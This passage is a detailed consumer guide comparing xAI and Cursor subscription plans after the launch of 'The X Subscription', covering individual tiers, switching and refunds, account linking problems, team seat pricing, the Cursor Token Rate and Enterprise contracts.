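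Ultra gives more usage per dollar than Heavy if its usage pool is more than two thirds the size of Heavy's. This seems likely, but xAI never published Heavy's limits. The tier summaries for Ultra don't mention the Heavy version of Grok, the slower model for hard problems that gave the old plan its name. Someone who pays $300 mainly for that model may want to confirm that Ultra includes it before giving up the old plan.

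Heavy subscribers who claimed the free Cursor Ultra plan in August and still have it pay $300 a month for both plans, including the $400 third-party allowance. The Ultra tier would cost them $200 plus the list price of any third-party use, so it would be cheaper only if that use stayed below $100 a month. With $400 of Claude use, they would pay $600, twice what they pay now.

X features probably don't affect the choice between Heavy and Ultra. A customer in *The annual Ultra discount now works against the people who prepaid* wrote that Heavy included X Premium+, whose benefits are also part of the Ultra tier.

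SuperGrok Plus and Super are easier to compare because both cost $100. Super also includes Cursor, but subscribers get more Grok usage only if its shared pool is larger than SuperGrok Plus's. The company has not published the size of either pool.

### Complaints from Cursor users

Few Cursor users seem to have commented publicly on whether the new tiers give more for the money. The main complaint since the launch is about Grok Bot, whose usage the company cut in early November. Musk blamed the cost. Most of the discussion of value on Cursor's forum dates from July and August, but several of those complaints apply equally to the new plans.

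One complaint was that customers couldn't tell what they were buying. In *Clarification needed*, a customer objected that the pricing page described the pool for Cursor's own models only as "Generous included usage". A staff member agreed that this was vague and recommended the same page.

Another customer asked whether Cursor would compensate annual subscribers if it reduced the doubled pool before their year was up. Staff replied that the company had no plans to reduce it but could not guarantee the same plans for a full year, so the usage included in an old plan could still change. They said Cursor had no fixed refund policy for such a change and would review each case individually.

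The customer who had prepaid for Cursor Ultra also complained that the plan didn't work with Grok Build, which SuperGrok Heavy subscribers could use. The customer said Cursor's support staff pointed to Grok Bot as the benefit Ultra subscribers had received after the acquisition. People who switch to the new Ultra tier get Grok Build but lose the $400 third-party allowance.

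## Switching from an old plan or keeping it

SpaceXSI lets subscribers keep an old plan at the same price without doing anything, or switch to The X Subscription and get a refund for the time left. They can also switch later, but Cursor treats the change as permanent. Anyone who is unsure risks little by waiting, though they might miss a limited-time offer.

### How to switch

1. Open the billing settings of the account with the old plan and look for the option to switch. SpaceXSI introduced it gradually, so some accounts may not have it yet.
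2. Note the terms of any limited-time offer there. SpaceXSI mentioned these offers in its launch announcement but gave no amounts or end dates.
3. Combine the Grok, X and Cursor accounts, using the "Combine accounts" link in the announcement. Include every account with a paid plan, because the automatic refund covers only the plans a subscriber combines.
4. Choose a tier and monthly or annual billing. A smaller tier is the safer first choice, since upgrades take effect immediately and downgrades do not.
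5. Pay the final Cursor invoice, if there is one. It covers on-demand usage that Cursor has not yet billed, and the switch waits until the subscriber pays it.
6. Check that the refund arrives. According to Cursor's *Refunds*, the old plans end at checkout and the refund for unused time is automatic.

After switching, subscribers manage everything on the Grok dashboard, even if they only use Cursor. Old plans stay where they were:

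| Plan | Where to change or cancel it | Who handles refund requests |
|---|---|---|
| The X Subscription | Grok dashboard | SpaceXSI |
| Old Cursor plan bought on the web | Cursor dashboard | Cursor |
| Old Cursor plan bought through Apple | Apple | Apple |
| SuperGrok bought on the web | Grok website | SpaceXSI |
| SuperGrok bought through Google Play | Google Play | SpaceXSI |
| SuperGrok bought through Apple | Apple | Apple |
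| X Premium or X Premium+ bought on the web | X | X |

If the button for managing SuperGrok on the web doesn't open, xAI suggests trying a private browser window, because ad blockers can interfere with it.

### What subscribers keep, and what they give up

People who stay on an old plan keep its price and features. On Cursor, they can still move between Pro, Pro+ and Cursor Ultra, or switch from monthly to yearly billing. They can switch from yearly to monthly only at the end of the paid year.

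A Cursor subscriber who switches gives up the old plan for good, even if the new tier turns out to be more expensive for them. They lose the separate monthly pools, including the allowance for third-party models. Cancelling has the same result, because Cursor no longer sells its old plans to new customers. Someone who cancels Cursor Pro for a few months should expect to pay the new prices when they return.

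Cursor customers have previously lost older terms by changing their subscriptions. Some still had the request-based pricing from before June 2025. According to a reply, apparently from staff, in the forum thread *Discussion*, they lost it permanently if they upgraded to Pro+ or Cursor Ultra, changed their billing cycle through the new checkout, or cancelled and resubscribed. The person replying also would not promise that the old pricing would last forever. SpaceXSI's promise that subscribers can keep their plans is more recent and more definite, but its announcement doesn't specify for how long.

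### How much money comes back

The refund for switching to The X Subscription depends on how much time is left. The credit for upgrading from one old Cursor plan to another depends instead on how much included usage is left, and Cursor states that the number of days makes no difference.

Suppose a Pro+ subscriber paid $60 and is ten days into a 30-day month. The table compares the credit for upgrading to Cursor Ultra with the refund for switching to any new tier.

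| Included usage already used | Credit on upgrading to Cursor Ultra | Refund on switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | $40 |
| Half | $30 | $40 |
| All | $0 | $40 |

A subscriber who has used their entire allowance by day ten still pays the full $200 for Cursor Ultra. Switching to the new Ultra tier also costs $200, but they get $40 back. This is an advantage for people who run out early, though they get the $40 only once and lose the third-party allowance.

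In August 2026, Cursor's staff appear to have described the upgrade rule differently in the forum thread *Is upgrading from Pro to Pro+ prorated?*, telling an annual Pro subscriber that the refund depended on unused days, not usage. The current help page is probably the better guide because it covers The X Subscription and so dates from after the launch.

The difference could be large for annual subscribers. The customer's plan year started on 22 April, so upgrading on 22 August would have left eight months unused, worth $128 of a $192 annual payment. Cursor also applies the usage rule to yearly plans, but doesn't explain on its refund page how it values the remaining months. Annual subscribers may want to ask support for the exact credit before upgrading.

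Cursor is much stricter with people who simply cancel. They can get their latest payment back only if Cursor charged it within the last 14 days and they have not used the plan in that billing period. Otherwise they keep access until the period ends and get no refund, unless consumer law in their country gives them more. Cursor also gives no partial refund to people who move down to a cheaper old plan. It does not refund money already spent on extra usage on the old plans or the new ones.

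### Plans bought through Apple or Google

The only exception Cursor names to the automatic refund is a Cursor plan billed by Apple. The subscriber has to cancel that plan with Apple and request any refund there. If they forget to cancel, Apple will presumably keep charging them for the old plan while they also pay for the new one. Cursor does cancel and refund separate Grok Bot subscriptions bought in its iPhone and Android apps, although it normally leaves refunds for those to Apple and Google.

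It is less clear what happens to SuperGrok plans bought through Apple. Cursor says the automatic refund covers SuperGrok and mentions no exception for Apple customers, but xAI says Apple handles all refunds for App Store purchases. These subscribers may want to check the active subscriptions on their phone after switching.

Subscribers who keep an old plan can move up to a higher one, for example from X Premium to X Premium+. On an iPhone, X refunds part of the earlier payment if they upgrade on the platform where they first subscribed.

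### Annual plans and the Cursor Ultra complaint

Cursor makes no exception for annual plans in its rule on switching. Someone who paid $1,920 for a year of Cursor Ultra and switches after six months should get about $960 back, assuming Cursor divides the payment evenly over the year. If they cancelled at that point instead, they would normally get nothing back. A year of the new Ultra tier costs $2,000, so the subscriber would pay about $1,040 more at checkout and be covered for six months longer.

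In August 2026, before this option existed, a customer complained in *The annual Ultra discount now works against the people who prepaid* about the free Cursor Ultra plan for SuperGrok Heavy subscribers. The customer saw the annual discount as a reward for committing to Cursor for a year, and felt that others were now getting a better deal without that commitment.

Heavy subscribers paid $3,000 a year, compared with $1,920, but the customer had already subtracted about $490 for X Premium+, which Heavy included and the customer didn't want. That left a difference of about $49 a month, for which Heavy subscribers got Cursor Ultra, the highest Grok limits and Grok Build. At X's web price of $395 a year for X Premium+, the difference is $57 a month, so the customer's argument holds with either figure.

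Prepaid customers kept everything they had bought and also had Grok Bot. However, they could not switch a prepaid Cursor Ultra plan to a SuperGrok plan, so they could not put the unused part of their payment toward the better offer.

Tech Dev Notes recorded that Cursor removed the free offer from its help pages on 21 August. The October refund let prepaid customers leave early, but only to switch to The X Subscription. Staying until the year ends is much cheaper for those who use most of the $400 monthly third-party allowance.

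### What can go wrong

| What the subscriber sees | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Charges for an old and a new plan | The old plan is on another account, or Apple bills it | Cancel the old plan where it was bought |
| A full charge and no credit after upgrading an old Cursor plan | The credit comes as a separate payment | Wait a few days, then contact support |
| A paid plan missing from one app | The subscriber used a different login | Sign in the same way as at purchase |
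| Grok Bot still asks for a plan after linking | The subscriber signed in to the wrong Cursor account | Sign in to the linked account |
| Usage limit unchanged after linking | The update can take a day | Wait 24 hours |
| "Already linked to another Cursor account" | An earlier link still exists | Contact support with both email addresses |

#### Paying for two plans

People with two Cursor accounts can end up with two plans. In the forum thread *Just subscribed to Pro today*, a customer worried because the billing page showed Pro+ as a new subscription. Someone replied that the checkout just looks that way, and that Cursor cancels the old plan automatically if both purchases use the same account email. With different emails, the customer pays for both. The same could happen when switching to The X Subscription, since an account that someone forgets to combine would presumably keep renewing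 its old plan.

A plan that seems to be missing may be under another login, because xAI ties each subscription to the login used to buy it. For example, someone who subscribed with Apple's "Hide My Email" address must keep signing in with Apple. It is worth trying any other logins before buying again. If a customer has been charged twice, Cursor asks them to contact support before disputing a charge with their bank, because a dispute could affect their account.

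#### Linking the wrong accounts

Linking a Grok account to a Cursor account is permanent, so subscribers on an old plan should check which Cursor account they are signed in to before they link the two.

Several customers in *Free Cursor Ultra with Grok* found that deleting the wrong Cursor account doesn't remove the link. One of them couldn't delete the account at first because of "outstanding invoices", although its billing page showed a paid balance of zero. Another customer started a free trial of Grok Bot and bought SuperGrok Heavy the next day, but Cursor would not upgrade the account. Some complained that only an AI assistant had answered their support requests.

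The new tiers don't need this link, so switching might help someone whose link is wrong. But combining accounts also requires the right logins. The switch is permanent, so anyone in this position should ask support before paying whether the old link will cause problems.

#### Buying from a reseller

SpaceXSI sells The X Subscription only through a company called X Subscription Corp., so a different company name at checkout is a clear warning sign. So is a seller who supplies a ready-made login. It is best to check before paying, because a buyer may not notice a problem until SpaceXSI suspends the account.

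### How to decide

1. List the products you use and what you pay for them now. If you pay separately for two or more, compare the total with the price of a single tier. If you only use Cursor and rarely run out, keeping the old plan is usually cheaper.
2. Look up last month's third-party use in Cursor's dashboard and add it to the price of the tier you are considering. Keep the old plan if the result is higher than your current bill, unless the extra products or usage are worth the difference to you.
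3. Check how long is left on the old plan and who bills it. If the refund is automatic, there is no need to wait for the renewal date. If Apple bills your Cursor plan, switching near the end of the period puts less money at risk.
4. If the costs are close, keep the old plan and compare again before it renews. An offer in your billing settings is a reason to decide sooner only if it saves more than you would lose in third-party usage.

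## Plans for teams and enterprises

Companies can buy The X Subscription through a Teams plan, where an administrator signs up online and pays by card for each seat, or through an Enterprise plan, where the company negotiates a contract with the sales team. Cursor's *Team Pricing* lists paid seats at $30 (Premium), $100 (Super) and $200 (Ultra) a month, the same prices as for individuals. Teams can't buy Plus.

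A team can mix all three kinds of seat. It can also assign Free seats, which suit finance or IT staff who manage the accounts without using the tools. A Free seat includes no AI use, but the person holding it can still use a personal plan.

### What a team gets for the same price

A team seat has the same weekly usage pool as the individual tier of the same name. The employer also gets tools for managing the accounts:

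- Single sign-on (SSO) lets employees log in with their company account instead of a separate password.
- Admin controls let managers add and remove people, set spending limits and turn on privacy mode for everyone, which keeps the company's code out of AI training.
- Central billing puts all the seats on one account.
- Usage analytics show how much each person uses and spends.

SpaceXSI also lists SOC 2 compliance, which means an outside auditor has examined how the company protects customers' data. The descriptions of team seats focus on AI and administration, so an employer who also wants checkmarks or an ad-free X timeline for staff may want to ask whether they are included before buying.

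Employees can't share their weekly pools, but they share one balance of prepaid credit, so one heavy user could empty it. To prevent this, administrators can set monthly limits for each person and for the whole team. On the old team plans, extra usage was on by default and Cursor billed it afterwards.

A company that adds a seat partway through the month pays only for the remaining days. Upgrades are prorated the same way, which helps with short busy periods. Moving someone from Premium to Super a week before a 30-day period ends costs about $16, and the administrator can schedule the move back down for the renewal date. Removing a person doesn't end the charge for their seat. The administrator also has to reduce the number of seats, and the lower bill starts with the next period.

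### Old and new seats

Cursor's old team plan had two types of paid seat, Standard and Premium. The names are confusing again because the old Premium seat corresponds to the new Super seat. The table pairs the seats that Cursor considers comparable.

| New seat | Price per month | Weekly usage | Old seat | Old price, billed monthly | Old price per month, billed annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
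| Premium | $30 | 1× | Standard | $40 | $32 |
| Super | $100 | 3.75× | Premium | $120 | $96 |
| Ultra | $200 | 12.5× | None | – | – |

Cursor's *Improvements to Teams Pricing* (2026), which introduced the old Premium seat in June, is the source for the old prices. A forum reply to astronaut1969 in *Team Premium not available at checkout* repeats all four prices.

The new Premium seat is cheaper than the old Standard seat, whether billed monthly or annually. Super costs $20 a month less than the old Premium seat for companies that paid monthly, but $4 a month more, or $48 a year per seat, for those that paid annually.

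Annual billing for the new seats would reverse this. At the annual prices for individuals, a Premium seat would cost $25 a month and a Super seat about $83. But Cursor lists those prices only for individual tiers, and the team prices it lists are monthly.

Cursor's *Members, Roles, and Seat Types* mentions yearly billing for teams at a 20% discount. However, 20% was the old discount, and the document directs administrators to the billing page on Cursor's website, which now handles only old plans. Cursor's *Billing and payments* says team plans renew on the date the team signed up, but doesn't say whether the new seats can renew yearly. It is safer for a company to budget for monthly prices unless the checkout offers an annual one.

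Existing teams can keep adding seats and changing seat types under the old plans, so a growing company can stay on the old prices. An owner or administrator can move the whole team to The X Subscription later.

### Three times the coding usage

SpaceXSI says the new team seats cost less than the old ones and include three times the coding usage. If so, the new Premium seat gives four times as much coding usage per dollar as the old Standard seat billed monthly, or 3.2 times as much as one billed annually. The new Super seat gives 3.6 times as much per dollar as the old Premium seat billed monthly, or 2.9 times as much as one billed annually.

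Given the company's own ratios, the claim can hardly be exactly true of both seats. The old Premium seat had five times the usage of a Standard seat, and Super has 3.75 times the usage of the new Premium seat. If a Standard seat has one unit of usage and the new Premium seat has three, Super has 11.25, which is 2.25 times the old Premium seat's five. For Super to have three times the usage of the old Premium seat, the new Premium seat would need four units.

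Both could be true if the old Premium seat's pool for Cursor models was only 3.75 times as large as Standard's. Both new seats could then have exactly three times the coding usage. Staff told fan.zhang, in *How much third-party API allowance does the Team plan include?*, and other customers that the old Premium seat had five times the total usage of Standard, and that the ratio did not apply to each pool separately.

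Outsiders can't check the claim against Cursor's most recent old seats, because Cursor has never published the size of their pools. The claim very probably holds against the smaller seats sold before the June change. According to staff in *Teams' first-party model pool* (2026), each of those seats had $20 of usage a month for all models combined. Three times that is $60, well below even the lower of the earlier estimates for Premium, about $160 a month.

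Customers complained about this at the time. One pointed out in fan.zhang's thread that a percentage of an unknown amount is still unknown, and that Cursor could shrink the pools without anyone noticing. Staff agreed that the missing figures made plans harder to compare before buying, but said the dashboard showed each person's remaining balance.

Part of the increase may also come from a low starting point. SpaceXSI promises individuals on the Premium tier at least twice the coding usage of Cursor Pro, and promises teams three times the coding usage of a Standard seat, but the new pool is the same size for both. If both multiples are exact, the $40 Standard seat had only two thirds of the Cursor-model usage of the $20 Pro plan.

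This fits the experience of one customer who moved five people from individual plans to Teams. The customer reported that 17 million tokens had used 10% of a team pool, while 340 million had used less than half of a Pro pool. By those figures, the team pool would be no more than a quarter the size of the Pro pool. Staff replied that token counts depend on the model and on how much text it reuses, but they thought the difference was worth investigating.

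A bigger pool also helps only people who would have used up the old one. When Cursor launched the old Premium seat, it expected the pool for its own models to cover a month of heavy agent use for 99% of users. If that was accurate, few users need three times as much. However, someone with exactly three times the old amount could use two thirds of it on the Grok chatbot and still have as much for coding as before.

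### What a team of ten pays

Suppose a company has eight people on the lower seat and two heavy users on the higher one.

| | Eight lower seats | Two higher seats | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old seats, billed monthly | $320 | $240 | $560 |
| Old seats, billed annually | $256 | $192 | $448 |
| New seats, billed monthly | $240 | $200 | $440 |

The company saves $120 a month, or 21%, if it used to pay monthly. If it paid annually, it saves $8.

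Those totals leave out the cost of third-party models, which the old seats partly covered and the new ones don't cover. The next table adds this cost for three levels of use, assuming the old seats would have covered all of it.

| Third-party use per month | Old seats, billed monthly | Old seats, billed annually | New seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $560 | $448 | $440 |
| $120 | $560 | $448 | $560 |
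| $360 | $560 | $448 | $800 |

The $360 is a guess at what the old seats covered, assuming $20 for each Standard seat and $100 for each Premium seat. The break-even points don't depend on this guess. For a company that paid monthly, the saving disappears once the ten people use an average of $12 each ($120 in total) of third-party models that their old seats covered. For a company that paid annually, it disappears at an average of 80 cents each.

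A team that codes only with Grok and Composer keeps the full saving and may save more. If the new Premium seat really has three times the usage of Standard, its usage is about 60% of the old Premium seat's. A heavy user who stayed below that level could take a $30 seat instead of a $100 one. With both heavy users on Premium, the team would pay $300 a month.

### The Cursor Token Rate

Teams pay more than individuals for most third-party models. Cursor charges Teams and Enterprise customers $0.25 per million tokens on top of the API list price, a fee it calls the Cursor Token Rate. A team that sends 400 million tokens a month through such models pays an extra $100 (400 × $0.25). Cursor says the fee covers search, processing and the custom models that help its agents work.

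The rate is the same for new input, cached input and output, so it adds the largest percentage to the price of cached input, which is the cheapest. For example, a model might cost $4 per million tokens for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $20 for output. If 360 million of the 400 million tokens were cached input, 36 million were new input and 4 million were output, the model would cost $72 + $144 + $80 = $296. The extra $100 would raise that by about a third. For the earlier example job on Claude Opus 5.5, which has no cached input, the rate adds only 11 cents to $2.60.

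Cursor's rate doesn't apply to Grok, Composer, or third-party models whose cached input costs less than $0.10 per million tokens, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A team could use one of these for simple tasks and save the more expensive models for difficult ones. Teams that use their own API key still pay Cursor's rate on top of what the model's maker charges.

Employees can also incur these costs without choosing a third-party model. Cursor is adding two Auto modes for teams, Balance and Intelligence, which send each request to whichever model seems suitable. If that is a third-party model, the team pays its list price and, unless the model is exempt, the Token Rate. Auto's Cost mode always draws on the weekly pool, so administrators who want predictable bills can ask staff to use it.

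The charge is older than The X Subscription. Cursor (2025) announced it in August 2025, when it applied to all agent use on team plans. Teams on old seats still pay it, first from their included third-party allowance, while teams on new seats pay it directly from prepaid credit.

### Grok Business

xAI launched Grok Business, a separate plan for companies that wanted the chatbot, on 30 December 2025 at $30 per person a month (*Introducing Grok Business and Grok Enterprise*, 2025). Employees could share conversations with colleagues and search the company's Google Drive through Grok, which showed them only files they already had permission to open. xAI promised not to train its models on the company's data. VentureBeat reported the same price and described the plan as aimed at small and medium-sized teams.

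Grok Business gained features during 2026. SpaceXAI, as the company was then called, listed the plan with image generation, voice, Grok Build, and connections to Slack, Notion and Salesforce. The plan also included SOC 2 compliance, central billing and usage analytics, but companies needed the more expensive Grok Enterprise for single sign-on.

A new Premium seat also costs $30 and adds Cursor and single sign-on. An employer that bought both Grok Business and a Standard Cursor seat paid $70 per person, or $700 a month for ten people, compared with $300 now. That employer could spend $400 a month on third-party use before the new seats became more expensive than the old ones. Companies that used only Cursor save much less.

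SpaceXSI's list of team features doesn't include the Google Drive search or the other connections, and the launch announcement doesn't list Grok Business among the plans customers can keep. A company that relies on those connections or on Grok Business should get a written answer from sales before switching.

### Enterprise contracts

SpaceXSI and Cursor publish what an Enterprise contract offers, but not what it costs.

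| | Teams | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $30, $100 or $200 per seat | Negotiated, with volume discounts |
| Usage pool | One for each person | One for the whole company, across Grok and Cursor |
| Single sign-on | Yes | Yes |
| SCIM | No | Yes |
| Audit logs | No | Yes |
| Payment | Card | Invoice or wire transfer |
| Support | Standard | Priority, with a named account team |
| Choice of where data is kept | Not mentioned | Yes |
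| Third-party models | List price plus the Token Rate | List price plus the Token Rate |

SCIM is a standard that lets a company's staff directory create and close accounts automatically. Without it, an administrator has to remember to remove each person who leaves. Audit logs record who did what and when, which helps a company investigate a security problem.

SpaceXSI also advertises dedicated infrastructure and custom rate limits, which determine how many requests a company can make in a given time. It gives no standard figures for these, for the size of the shared pool or for the discounts, so companies have to get a quote. It does publish one surcharge, which adds 10% to the price of eligible models when a company keeps its data in a particular region. With the surcharge, $2,000 of use on those models would cost $2,200.

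The shared pool matters most when some people use far more than others. On a team with ten Premium seats, for example, five people might need one and a half times their weekly pool while the other five use half of theirs. The team has enough in total, but on a Teams plan the five heavy users would run out, and moving them to Super would cost another $350 a month. A shared pool of the same total size would cover everyone, but whether it would cost less than the extra $350 depends on the contract.

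Which plan a company needs depends on its requirements, not its number of employees. Cursor recommends Teams to any customer happy to manage without a salesperson, and invites larger teams to ask about volume discounts. A company needs Enterprise if it pays only by invoice, if its security rules require SCIM or audit logs, or if it has to keep data in a particular country or region. Single sign-on alone is not a reason to choose Enterprise because Teams includes it too, although SpaceXSI lists it among Enterprise's selling points.
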